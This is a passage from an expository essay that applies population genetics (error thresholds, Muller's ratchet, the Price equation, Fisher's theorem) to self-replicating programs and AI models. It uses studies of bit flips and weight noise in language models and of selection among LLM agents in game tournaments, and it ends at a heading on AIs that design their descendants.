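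Some mutations that were neutral under the old tests also proved beneficial under a new one. The team planted a bug in each of 11 programs, generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, and only then ran a test that exposed the bug. In eight of the programs, at least one variant passed.

None of this refutes Ray, because the edits moved whole statements or instructions, which remain valid wherever they end up. The edits resemble mutations in Tierra in that respect. A random bit flip in real machine code can also change an operand or an address, and probably does more damage.

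### Computer viruses

Computer viruses are the obvious place to look for copying errors outside the laboratory, because they have made enormous numbers of copies on ordinary machines. LaBar's team and Ray both give them as an example of replicators that don't evolve.

Macro viruses, which spread inside word-processor documents in the 1990s, may be an exception. Faulty copying reportedly produced some new variants that still worked. A macro virus is a script that the word processor interprets as it runs, so damage to one part doesn't necessarily stop the rest.

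### One wrong bit in a neural network

A neural network is encoded as a very long list of numbers, most of which have a small influence on the output. Unlike a conventional program, it has no jumps or addresses that an error could break. How much a flipped bit matters depends mainly on the bit's position within its number.

Many language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit gives the sign. Eight bits give the *exponent*, which sets the scale of the number as a power of two, and the remaining seven give the *fraction*, which determines its exact value at that scale. For a weight of 0.5, flipping one bit has these effects:

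| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Nearly all weights in a language model are smaller than 2, and for these the highest exponent bit is always 0. Flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, which usually swamps everything else the network computes. One bit in 16 is of this type, hence the estimate of 27 ruined models out of 430. The next few exponent bits are normally 1, and flipping one of them shrinks the weight to almost nothing.

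In experiments, bit flips did the most damage in the exponent. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes faults injected into the arithmetic during the training of a small model with 60 million parameters. Flips in the sign and fraction bits made no noticeable difference. Flips in the two lowest exponent bits raised the model's error, and flips in the higher ones produced results that weren't numbers. These faults hit numbers in the middle of a calculation, but *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports a similar weakness in stored weights. A single random flip among the exponent bits in the first five blocks of layers cut the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to 6%.

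Not every exponent flip seems to do this much harm. If each one did, half of all random errors would ruin a model, since half of the 16 bits belong to the exponent. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a model named Phi averaged 64% accuracy over 13 benchmarks with one flipped bit, and 62% with two in the same weight. Even if the undamaged model had scored 100%, at most 36% of the single flips could have reduced its score to zero. For bfloat16, the share of random flips that ruin a model is probably between one in 16 and 36%.

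A copying error that shrinks a weight to almost nothing usually has very little effect, but a few weights, called *super weights*, are exceptions. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting them to zero critically damages two OLMo models, one with about 1 billion parameters and one with about 7 billion. But setting the largest weights to zero in a Qwen model and a Gemma model had no effect. Either these two models have no super weights, or looking for the largest weights is not the way to find them.

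Changing the number format can remove the worst errors. Weights rounded to 8-bit integers have no exponents, so a flipped bit can move a weight by at most about half of the available range. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on a 125-million-parameter model in this format, with each bit having a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. If the trials covered all the weights in the model's main layers, about 200,000 bits flipped in each trial. The model stayed close to normal in most trials, but in 26 of them its text predictions became drastically worse.

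Flipping a single bit could reproduce some of these failures. If one flip caused each failure, only about one flip in 4 million was catastrophic, compared with an estimated rate of at least one in 16 for bfloat16. The calculation is crude and compares different models, but a gap this wide is hard to explain without the encoding.

### Small changes to every weight

Rounding and further training change nearly every weight a little, rather than one weight a lot. Several recent studies have tested something similar by adding to each weight a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

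Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models and compared their test scores with the original's. On a set of school maths problems, none of the copies of the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) matched or beat the original, while 64% of the copies of the largest (32 billion) did. On Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest. If a test score can stand in for fitness, the copies that matched or beat the original had neutral or beneficial mutations, and large models tolerate this type of mutation far better than small ones do.

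However, copies that did better on one task tended to do worse on others, and some of the gain came from putting answers in the format that the marking program required. Gan and Isola tested this with a 3-billion-parameter model, taking a majority vote on each answer among the 50 best noisy copies. Corrected formats accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the gain and corrected reasoning for 12.3.

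Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, doubt that the gains depend much on changing the weights. They reproduced the gains, but got similar ones by adding noise to a single block of the network. They also tried leaving all the weights unchanged and giving each copy a fixed random preference for some words over others. On a set of competition maths problems, this raised a model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to all the weights raised it to 74.7% with the same number of copies. They attribute most of the gain to producing varied answers, selecting the best copies and taking a majority vote among their answers, though they don't rule out that useful variants exist near the original weights.

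A gain that comes from voting is irrelevant to evolution, because a mutant has to replicate on its own, without 49 others to outvote its mistakes. It is more useful to test single copies on questions that weren't used to select them, because the best of several hundred copies will always look good partly by luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test of this type, with 300 noisy copies at each of several noise levels. The 20 copies with the highest scores then answered new questions. On the school maths problems, 12 of 18 models had copies that were still better than the original, and the average share of such copies was 0.20. For three other behaviours, no model had any. Beneficial mutations of this type seem to exist, but they are much more common for some tasks than for others.

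Helpful copying errors become rarer as a model improves. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles. At several points during tuning, they made 300 noisy copies of the model at each of nine noise levels, from σ = 0.0001 to 0.002. Before tuning, noise hardly changed the average score but widened the spread, so many copies did better than the original and many did worse. After 500 rounds of tuning, nearly all copies with σ = 0.001 were worse than their parent, and some copies still beat it only at the lowest noise levels.

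A replicator that selection has already improved would probably have few beneficial mutations left, and most of those would be small. Its position is roughly like being near the top of a hill. Halfway up, a random step is about as likely to lead up as down, but near the top most steps lead down, and a long step leads further down than a short one.

In this experiment, the parent kept improving even when all of its copies were worse, because the tuning method compares the copies with each other, not with the parent. In each round, the program makes 30 noisy copies, scores them and discards them all. It then moves the parent's weights a little towards the noise of the copies that scored above average, and away from the noise of those that scored below. If the parent scores 80 and the copies score between 60 and 70, the noise of the copy that scored 70 is still a better direction to move in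 than the noise of the one that scored 60. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced the method for models of this size, and used it to raise a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Countdown from 10.0% to 60.5%.

Natural selection has no such outer program to compare failures and average them. If all 30 offspring of a self-replicating model were worse than their parent, the lineage would do best by making exact copies.

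## How the error rate decides whether working mutants arise and last

The expected number of errors per copy, U, and the neutral fraction, v, are enough to estimate roughly how many copies of a program will work and how many of the working copies will differ from their parent.

### Viable copies and viable mutants

Suppose a genome has 100 symbols. Seventy of them must be right for the program to replicate, and the other 30 can be anything, so v is 0.3. If the copier gets each symbol wrong with probability u, independently of the rest, a copy works when all 70 critical symbols come out right, which has probability (1 − u)^70. A genome of length L has L(1 − v) critical symbols, so the share of viable copies is

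(1 − u)^(L(1 − v)) ≈ e^(−U(1 − v))

An exact copy needs the other 30 symbols to be right as well, and the share of exact copies is e^(−U). Subtracting the exact copies from the viable ones leaves the viable mutants:

e^(−U(1 − v)) − e^(−U)

This calculation ignores beneficial mutations, which are too rare to change the shares much. It counts all harmful mutations as lethal, although many only slow a program down, and it assumes that neutral mutations stay neutral when combined. Lenski and colleagues' tests of several mutations at once suggest that the true shares at high error rates may be somewhat larger.

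For v = 0.3, the formulas give:

| Errors per copy (U) | Exact copies | Viable mutants | Copies that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| 1.19 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 3 | 5% | 7% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 97% |

When errors are rare, the share of viable mutants is close to Uv, so twice as many errors produce twice as many viable mutants. The share keeps growing as long as exact copies disappear faster than viable copies do. It peaks when the two disappear equally fast, which happens when

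e^(−U) = (1 − v) e^(−U(1 − v)), or U = −ln(1 − v) / v

For v = 0.3 this is the 1.19 in the table.

The best error rate doesn't depend strongly on v, rising from about 1.05 errors per copy when a tenth of mutations are neutral to 2.6 when nine tenths are. But the share of viable mutants at the peak rises from 4% to 70%, so a program that tolerates errors well can produce far more working variants than a brittle one can at any error rate. At the average neutral fraction that Schulte and colleagues measured in ordinary software, 36.8%, the share peaks at about 17%.

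Clustered errors, like those from a faulty disk, produce fewer viable mutants because they fall on a few copies, most of which fail.

### How many errors a population can survive

A population also has to replace itself. If each parent makes k copies in its lifetime, k e^(−U(1 − v)) of them are viable on average, and the population lasts only if

k e^(−U(1 − v)) > 1, or U < ln(k) / (1 − v)

With ten copies per parent and v = 0.3, the population can persist only if U stays below 3.3. At U = 3, the average parent leaves 1.2 viable offspring, so the population can grow. At U = 4, it leaves 0.6, and a population of 1,000 shrinks to a single program in about 14 generations.

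The error rate that yields the most viable mutants can drive a population extinct. At U = 1.19, only 43% of copies are viable, so a parent has to make more than 2.3 copies on average to replace itself. A program that makes two copies and then disappears would die out at that rate.

The number of copies k depends on how long a parent survives. *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox of the Origin* contrasts bacteria, in which the mother disappears when she divides into two daughters, with a self-replicating molecule, which remains after making a copy and can replicate again. If nothing destroys the molecule, there is no extinction threshold. Software is like the molecule, because a program normally keeps its own genome intact while it copies itself. If nobody deletes the program, it can still copy itself again after producing a thousand broken copies. In Tierra, the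 reaper eventually deletes every program, so k is finite and the limit on U applies.

### Eigen's error threshold

A population can survive and still lose its best genome. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this in 1971, in a theory of self-replicating molecules. In its simplest version, the fittest genome leaves s times as many copies as any other, and all the others are equally fit. A share e^(−U) of the fittest genome's copies are exact. If mutants hardly ever turn back into the fittest genome, it keeps its place only if

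s e^(−U) > 1, or U < ln(s)

Dividing by the length of the genome gives the *error threshold*, the highest error rate per symbol at which selection can keep the fittest genome in the population:

u ≈ ln(s) / L

*Error Thresholds on Dynamic Fitness-Landscapes* (Nilsson and Snoad, 1999) also gives the share of the population held by the fittest type when it survives, (s e^(−U) − 1) / (s − 1). If this type leaves ten times as many copies as its rivals (s = 10), it makes up 44% of the population when half of its copies are exact (e^(−U) = 0.5), 11% when a fifth are, and 0% when a tenth are.

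A genome twice as long can tolerate only half the error rate per symbol. According to Solé and De Domenico (2025), in *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life*, later measurements in RNA viruses confirmed this inverse relation. For an 80-instruction program with twice the fertility of its rivals, the error threshold is about one error in 115 instructions, well above Tierra's copy-mutation rate. For a model with 27 billion weights and the same advantage, the threshold is 1.6 × 10⁻¹² per bit. Neutral mutations raise the threshold because neutral mutants are as fit as the original. If these mutants count as members of the fittest type, U(1 − v) replaces U in the condition.

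The threshold depends on the best type's advantage over its rivals, while extinction depends on the absolute number of viable offspring a program leaves. Suppose the best program leaves 10.5 copies and every other program leaves 10, whatever its genome. The threshold is then U = ln(1.05), or 0.049. With one error in every ten copies, the best type leaves only 9.5 exact copies and the other programs displace it, but the population is in no danger of extinction.

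In the opposite case, every mutation is lethal, so the best program has no rivals. It persists until U reaches ln(10.5), about 2.4, when the whole population dies out.

Real programs lie somewhere in between, and biologists have argued over whether the threshold exists for them. They describe the problem with a *fitness landscape*, an imaginary terrain in which each genome is a place, its fitness is the height of the ground, and the number of mutations between two genomes is the distance. Eigen's simplest case is a single peak on a flat plain. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, objected that the plain is unrealistic because every mutant on it can replicate. Mutants that can't replicate don't compete, he argued, so in an infinite population some individuals will always remain on the peak. He cited a proof by Wagner and Krall that an error threshold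 can exist only if no genotype is lethal.

Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, replied that the proof covers only genomes arranged in a line, each of which can mutate only to its neighbours. A real genome can mutate in many directions, and in several places at once. In their own model, each non-lethal error reduced the reproduction rate by 1%. Without lethal genotypes, the fittest type's share of the population declined smoothly as the error rate rose, with no threshold. When they made 95% of genotypes lethal, that share collapsed suddenly at a critical error rate.

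Near the error threshold, mutants can displace the fittest genome. The proposed explanation is that some changes leave a mutant's fitness the same. Two errors in one copy can repair a damaged site and damage a good one, turning a mutant into another that is just as fit. The fittest genome has no damage to repair, so it cannot gain from such exchanges. Its mutants therefore have a slightly lower effective mutation rate, which is enough of an advantage near the threshold for them to replace it.

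Eigen's calculation also suggests that Takeuchi and Hogeweg are right. If a share d of mutations is lethal and all other mutants are equally fit, mutants multiply in proportion to 1 − d(1 − e^(−U)), because a copy of a mutant fails only if it mutates again and the new mutation is lethal. The fittest type multiplies in proportion to s e^(−U). If it is twice as fertile as the others (s = 2), the threshold is at U = 0.69 when no mutations are lethal, 1.1 when half are, and 3.0 when 95% are. The threshold disappears only when all mutations are lethal. But at U = 3.0 only about 5% of the fittest type's copies are exact, so the population will die out before it reaches the threshold unless each parent of that type makes at least 21 copies. Wilke's conclusion may therefore often hold in practice for programs that break easily, even though the threshold exists in theory.

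Part of the dispute is about definitions. Dixit, Srivastava and Vishnoi (2012), in *A Finite Population Model of Molecular Evolution*, say there is no consensus on how to define the error threshold. In most cases a population becomes perfectly random only when the copier gets half of all bits wrong, so researchers have to decide how close to random a population must be to count as past the threshold, and different measures give different thresholds. They also show that the threshold for a finite population approaches Eigen's as the population grows.

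### Turing machines at the threshold

In *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, Musso and Feverati (2011) tested the threshold on Turing machines, which are very simple programs. A Turing machine moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols according to a set of rules. Each rule's three entries specify what to write, which way to move and which state to go to next. An outer program copied the machines, which didn't copy themselves, as in Hintze's bus timetable example.

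Each run began with 300 machines and lasted 50,000 generations. In each generation, the outer program sometimes added unused rules to a machine, and it changed each entry at random with a fixed probability. It then paired the machines and scored their output against the binary digits of π, with a maximum possible score of 125. The machine with the better score left two copies and the other left none. If the scores were equal, each machine left one copy.

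Since the best machines can at most double in number in each generation, they last only if at least half of their copies escape harmful mutations. Musso and Feverati counted mutations in rules that a machine actually used as harmful and all others as neutral. If m is the probability of changing an entry, the largest number of active rules that selection can maintain is then about

ln(2) / (3m)

The limit is about 635 rules at a mutation rate of one change per 2,700 entries, but only 31 rules at one change per 136. In the simulations, the best machines seldom exceeded the limit for their mutation rate.

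Musso and Feverati made 3,740 runs, with 11 mutation rates and 17 rates of adding rules. The highest average score, 50.6, came at an intermediate mutation rate of about one change in 2,700 entries. They explain that at lower rates selection had too little variation to work on, while at higher rates the threshold kept the amount of active code too small. At the best rate, the top machines averaged 334 active rules, which works out at 0.36 harmful mutations per copy, about half the threshold of ln(2), or 0.69.

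The populations also tended to evolve towards the threshold. A new active rule can raise a machine's score, but it also adds three entries in which a mutation can do harm, so machines become more vulnerable as they improve. Many machines used more active rules than necessary. Among those that scored 47, some had 131 and others 443. Once a population was close to the threshold, it could add few more rules, and its score rose very slowly. No run scored above 70, although a machine with 300 active rules could in principle have produced the whole tape correctly.

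A self-replicating program that gains abilities by adding code could face the same limit. Musso and Feverati argue that the result needs only fairly mild conditions: no machine copies perfectly, better machines are more exposed to harmful mutations, and improvements are never too unlikely. The first condition barely holds for software that checks its copies, so copying errors do not limit the length of its genome in practice. The result also does not apply if programs improve mainly by reorganising the code they have.

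### Losing the best type by chance

A small population can lose its best type even when the error rate is well below the threshold. Suppose a Turing machine with a new top score leaves two copies, and each has a 30% chance of a harmful mutation. Both copies will be damaged 9% of the time, and the improvement will then usually disappear. If there are 50 such machines, the chance of losing all of them at once is negligible.

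Musso and Feverati calculated how long a new best type should last on average if it starts as a single machine. The expected time increased by orders of magnitude as the number of active rules fell below the limit. Their simulations agreed very well with the calculation for types that lasted up to about 100 generations. Types expected to last much longer were often still present when the run ended. Those that did disappear had mostly done so early, so the simulated times were too short.

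Eventual loss of the best type is certain in this calculation because it leaves out mutations that recreate that type. The same process can happen repeatedly when mutations are only slightly harmful. For example, a population of 1,000 programs might average 0.05 harmful mutations per copy, with each mutation reducing fitness by 1%. Selection removes these mutations as fast as copying adds them when the average program carries 0.05/0.01 = 5 of them. The share with none is then e^(−5), or 0.7%, which is about seven programs.

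Sooner or later, all seven will fail to leave an undamaged copy. The best programs left will have one harmful mutation each, and they can disappear in the same way, leaving programs with two. Biologists call this *Muller's ratchet*, because each loss is very hard to reverse. In a population of 100,000, about 670 programs would have no harmful mutations, so these losses would happen much less often.

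The ratchet alone does not make a population smaller. Many models fix the number of individuals, so the survivors fill the available places however badly they all replicate. Wilke calls this soft selection and notes that such a population by definition cannot go extinct. Under hard selection, the population shrinks if its members leave too few viable offspring. Suppose the programs in the example leave 1.2 viable offspring each at first, and memory limits their number to 1,000. Each turn of the ratchet cuts their fertility by about 1%, so after 19 turns they leave fewer than one each and no longer fill the memory. A smaller population has fewer undamaged programs to spare, so the ratchet turns faster and the population shrinks further.

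This process, called *mutational meltdown*, can destroy a population that initially meets the condition k e^(−U(1 − v)) > 1, because slightly damaged programs are viable and pass on the damage. A small population of models that copy their weights imperfectly could die out in the same way. According to Wilke, meltdown can occur in any fitness landscape if the population is small enough, the mutation rate high enough or the selection hard enough. He therefore objects when virologists use Eigen's threshold, which by itself does not predict extinction, to explain how some drugs kill viruses by raising their mutation rate.

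### When the slower program wins

If two programs differ in both speed and robustness, the error rate can decide which of them wins. Suppose a fast program makes ten copies per generation, but only a tenth of its mutations are neutral. A slower program of the same length makes six copies, and 60% of its mutations are neutral. The formula for viable copies gives their average numbers of viable offspring:

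| Errors per copy (U) | Fast, fragile program | Slow, robust program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The slow program overtakes the fast one when the number of errors per copy, U, rises just above one. At three errors per copy, the slow program can survive while the fast one dies out. The two are evenly matched when U equals the logarithm of the ratio of copies, here ln(10/6), divided by the difference in neutral fractions, here 0.5.

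Wilke, Wang and colleagues showed in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001) that when the error rate was high, Avida programs that replicated more slowly but were more robust to mutation outcompeted faster ones. "Flattest" refers to the shape of the fitness landscape. A fast, fragile program sits on a high, steep peak, and at high error rates most of its descendants end up far down the slopes. The slower program's peak is lower but flatter, so its descendants stay near the top and are fitter on average.

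Mathematical models of smooth landscapes lead to the same conclusion. In *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations for quadratic fitness* (2024), only the height of a peak matters without mutation, but with enough mutation a population can go extinct even on a very high peak if the peak is steep. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a similar calculation for bell-shaped peaks.

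Some virologists doubted that these results applied to real populations, which are too small to explore more than a tiny part of the landscape. In response, Wilke cites an experiment by Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), who made fast digital organisms compete with robust ones in populations of different sizes. Their programs were 54 to 272 instructions long. Population size had only a minor effect on the error rate at which the robust programs began to win, and they still won consistently at high error rates in populations of only 250.

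In 2005 Wilke could find no experiment that clearly showed the effect in RNA viruses. The next year, *The fittest versus the flattest*, by Codoñer and colleagues, reported experimental confirmation in subviral pathogens, which are infectious agents simpler than viruses.

Selection can also make a population more robust over time, because programs that tolerate errors leave more viable offspring. Wilke cites simulations of RNA in which this happened when the product of population size and mutations per copy was well above one. That product is 10 for 1,000 programs with U = 0.01, but only 0.43 for 1,000 copies of the 27-billion-weight model at the illustrative rate of 0.00043 errors per copy. At that rate, the difference in robustness between the two programs in the table would give the robust one only 0.02% more viable offspring, so selection would have almost no tendency to favour robust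 models.

### Waiting for an improvement

The calculations so far have left out beneficial mutations, which a population needs to adapt. A single beneficial mutant can easily disappear by chance. In a stable population, a mutant with a 10% advantage leaves 1.1 offspring on average. If the number of offspring varies at random around that average, the mutant leaves none about a third of the time.

For a small advantage a, the chance that the mutant eventually takes over is about a or 2a, depending on the model. In *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, Drossel derives a for a population in which individuals die and reproduce one at a time, and gives 2a for one in which a whole new generation replaces the old. In the second model, a mutant with a 10% advantage has a chance of about 0.2.

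If N is the size of the population and b the share of mutations that are beneficial, then NUb beneficial mutants appear per generation when errors are rare. The average waiting time for one that establishes itself is therefore

1 / (NUb × 2a)

In a population of 1,000 replicators with U = 0.01, ten mutations arise per generation. If one mutation in 10,000 is beneficial, a beneficial mutant appears about once in 1,000 generations. Only one in five of these mutants establishes itself, so the wait for one that does is about 5,000 generations. The spread is much faster. With a 10% advantage, the ratio of mutants to non-mutants grows by 10% per generation, so the mutants become the majority after about 70 generations.

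A higher error rate shortens the wait only up to a point, because a beneficial error is useless in a copy that also has a lethal one. The share of copies with a beneficial mutation and no lethal ones is roughly

Ub e^(−U(1 − v))

which is greatest at U = 1/(1 − v), or 1.43 errors per copy for v = 0.3. At that rate only 37% of copies are viable, so a parent has to make at least three copies to replace itself. Real populations may do better with fewer errors. Musso and Feverati's machines did best at 0.36 harmful mutations per copy, whereas this calculation would put the optimum at one.

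As U approaches zero, nearly all copies are viable and copying errors no longer threaten extinction, but almost no mutants arise. Each tenfold reduction in errors makes the wait for an improvement to establish itself ten times longer. At 0.00043 errors per copy, with the other numbers unchanged, this would happen about once in 116,000 generations. If a generation lasted a day, the wait would be more than 300 years, compared with 14 years at U = 0.01. If every copy of the 27-billion-weight model had to pass a hash check, the wait would be about 10⁸² generations.

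A population that already has the best genome loses nothing by making exact copies, as long as its environment stays the same. Nilsson and Snoad modelled a changing environment, in which the fitness peak moves to a neighbouring genome at regular intervals. The old best type then becomes ordinary, and one of its mutants becomes the best. The population can follow only if enough copies of that mutant already exist and can multiply before the peak moves again. This sets a lower limit on the error rate as well as an upper one.

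If the fitness peak moves every two generations and the best type is five times as fit as the rest, a population with 50-symbol genomes can keep up only when the error rate is between 0.0003 and 0.012 per symbol. The upper limit falls as genomes get longer but the lower limit does not, so the usable range narrows. If the peak moves every generation, a population with 50-symbol genomes cannot keep up at any error rate unless the best type is at least 7.8 times as fit as the rest. For 5,000-symbol genomes, the best type must be at least 13 times as fit.

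If the peak moves slowly, the lower limit on the error rate can be extremely small, such as 10⁻²² errors per symbol, because Nilsson and Snoad assume an infinite population. In an infinite population, even the rarest mutant is always present in some tiny proportion and can multiply once the peak moves. A population of 1,000 programs with that error rate would almost certainly lack the mutant it needed and would stay at the peak's old position.

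## What selection can do when every copy is exact

A population of exact copiers can still change under selection if its members differ at the start. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, can be used to calculate how much. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, by the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris, derives the equation for a population that reproduces in separate generations and consists of types with fixed fitnesses.

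### The Price equation

The average of a trait, such as the length of a program, can change from one generation to the next for two reasons. Programs with high values of the trait may leave more offspring than others, and offspring may differ from their parents. The Price equation adds up the two effects:

change in the average trait = selection term + mutation term

To write this in symbols, let x_n be the share of the population that belongs to type n, f_n the fitness of that type and z_n its value for the trait. A bar marks the population average, and z′_n is the average trait among the offspring of type n. Then

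z̄(next) − z̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ (x_n f_n / f̄)(z′_n − z_n)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if fitter programs tend to have higher values of the trait, and negative if they tend to have lower ones. The sum is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, over all the offspring.

Suppose half the programs in a population have 80 instructions and leave 10 offspring each, while the other half have 90 instructions and leave 11. The average length is 85. If all copies are exact, the longer programs make up 11/21 of the next generation, and the average length rises to 85.24. The selection term is therefore 0.24 and the mutation term is zero. If the copier dropped one instruction from three in every ten copies, the mutation term would be −0.3 and the average length would fall to 84.94, even though the longer programs leave more offspring.

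Selection raises the average of any inherited trait that is correlated with high fitness, so average program length can rise even if length isn't the reason some programs have more offspring.

### Fisher's theorem

With exact copying, every z′_n equals z_n, so the mutation term disappears. Fitness is itself a trait, and putting it in place of z gives

f̄(next) − f̄ = Var(f) / f̄

The same result follows from the shares. In one generation, type n's share goes from x_n to x_n f_n / f̄, so the new average fitness is the average of f² divided by f̄. Subtracting the old average leaves (average of f² − f̄²) / f̄. The numerator is the variance, Var(f), which measures how widely fitness is spread in the population, so average fitness rises by Var(f) / f̄.

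This is a version of the *fundamental theorem of natural selection*, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. It stops rising when the variance reaches zero, when every remaining program has the highest fitness that was present at the start.

If two variants copy themselves exactly and one leaves 11 offspring for every 10 the other leaves, the ratio of the fitter variant to the other grows by 10% per generation. If the fitter variant starts at 1% of the population, this ratio starts at 1 to 99 and must grow by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801 for that variant to reach 99%. This takes ln(9,801) / ln(1.1), or about 96 generations.

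| Generation | Share of the fitter variant | Average fitness | Variance | Rise in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 24 | 9% | 10.09 | 0.082 | 0.008 |
| 48 | 49% | 10.49 | 0.250 | 0.024 |
| 72 | 91% | 10.91 | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| 96 | 99% | 10.99 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Average fitness rises fastest when the two variants are equally common, because the variance in fitness is greatest then. By about generation 121, a population of 1,000 would have, on average, only one of the less fit programs left. Once that one is gone, average fitness stays at 11 as long as copying remains exact. Exact copying would never produce a program that could leave 12 offspring, even if that program differed from the surviving one by a single instruction.

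### Perfect copying in simulations

Allen Downey's textbook *Think Complexity* describes a simulation in which agents have eight-bit genomes and each bit contributes a random amount to fitness. The simulation starts with one agent for each of the 256 possible genomes. An agent's chance of surviving a time step equals its fitness, and exact copies of other agents replace those that die.

Over ten runs, average fitness rose quickly and then levelled off. When the last agent with a particular genome died, that genome could not reappear, so the number of different genomes could only go down. If the simulation ran long enough, all the agents would end up with the same genome.

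The genome that takes over need not be the best one, because chance also affects which genomes survive, and Fisher's theorem leaves chance out. If only one agent carries a genome with a fitness of 0.7, the genome has a 30% chance of losing that agent in the first step. Downey also ran a version in which fitness had no effect on survival or reproduction, and average fitness drifted up or down at random.

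Downey then gave each copy a 5% chance of one flipped bit, and this time he started with 100 identical agents. In all ten runs the population moved towards the best genome, usually with between 5 and 15 different genomes present at a time. After 500 steps of a further run, he replaced all the fitness values with new ones. Average fitness dropped, then climbed again as agents with better-suited genomes spread. A population of exact copiers that had already settled on one genome could not have recovered, because it would have had no variation for selection to act on.

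*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) also compared exact and inexact copying, using simulated AI models. Each model was a set of abstract "beliefs", and models that scored higher on a test left more offspring. Under the strongest selection, average fitness ended at 0.698 when copies were exact and at 0.962 when copying sometimes swapped a belief for another from a common pool.

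In the simpler versions of the simulation, which all used exact copying, stronger selection made the population uniform sooner but changed the final fitness only moderately, so it did not make up for the missing variation. The size of the gain from mutation probably depends a good deal on the pool, which supplied ready-made beliefs, many with high scores. Random changes to a program would produce far fewer improvements.

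### Spread, sorting and continued adaptation

Replicators don't need variation to spread. If a worm copies itself to one new machine per hour and so does each copy, it will be on more than a million machines after 20 hours, even if every copy is identical. Identical copies can fill the available memory, crowd out other programs and compete with each other for processor time. Some will leave more copies than others because they landed on faster machines. They can also die out together, since a security update that stops one will stop them all.

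Exact copying also allows *sorting*, in which selection changes the proportions of types that already exist. Sorting is usually modeled with replicator dynamics, in which a type's share rises if its fitness is above the population average and falls if it is below. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied this rule to equal shares of three types of agent built on the language model Kimi-K2, and in one of the games a single type came to dominate. Under replicator dynamics, a type that starts with a share of zero stays at zero.

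Models from several developers form a mixed population of this sort. Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that the market constantly weeds out unsuccessful AIs, though they dispute that this will make AIs selfish. The weeding out doesn't require any of the models to change.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which language models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. A typical tournament began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. After each of five phases, the tournament multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of the ratio of its score to the average, then rounded the result. A strategy with two copies that scored 40%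 of the average was left with 0.32 copies, so it went extinct. In one tournament, Google's Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals.

In one tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put an agent that plays at random back into the population in every phase to keep it from settling. Selection could then remove that agent again, but the population gained no new strategy, because the random player had been one of the original ten.

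Sorting does not always improve a population. Fisher's theorem assumes that each type has a fixed fitness, but fitness often depends on which other types are present. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial language models play a game in groups of six. Each player received 40 units and could contribute some of them to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool missed its target, a catastrophe could destroy everything the players had kept. All six faced the same outcome, so whoever contributed least did best within the group.

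The team used the payoffs from these games to calculate which model would spread if agents tended to copy more successful agents. In a population of six agents, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups failed more often as a result. In a randomly mixed population of 30, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best when the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high. The winner depended on population size, but in both cases it was one of the original five models.

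*Continued adaptation*, in which improvements build on earlier improvements, needs a supply of new variants. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, reach the same conclusion for selection between two fixed behaviours, where adaptation is impossible if nobody has the better one at the start. Hintze faced this problem in practice. The simplest self-replicating language model copied itself too well to show whether selection could improve it, so Hintze built a deliberately poor copier.

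### Why inheritance must also be reliable

Selection can't spread a new variant whose offspring don't resemble it. In the example with 10 and 11 offspring, suppose some offspring of each type switch to the other. If 1% switch, the fitter variant levels off at 90% of the population instead of taking over. If 10% switch, it levels off at 59%. If half switch, an offspring's type doesn't depend on its parent's, and the fitter variant stays at 50%.

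In the Price equation, the mutation term is then negative and cancels the selection term. Harris notes that mutation is expected to lower average fitness in living organisms too, because most mutations are harmful, so average fitness is guaranteed to rise only when mutation rates are very low. If copying is exact, new variants have to come from another source, and the replicators might design them.

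### AIs that design their descendants

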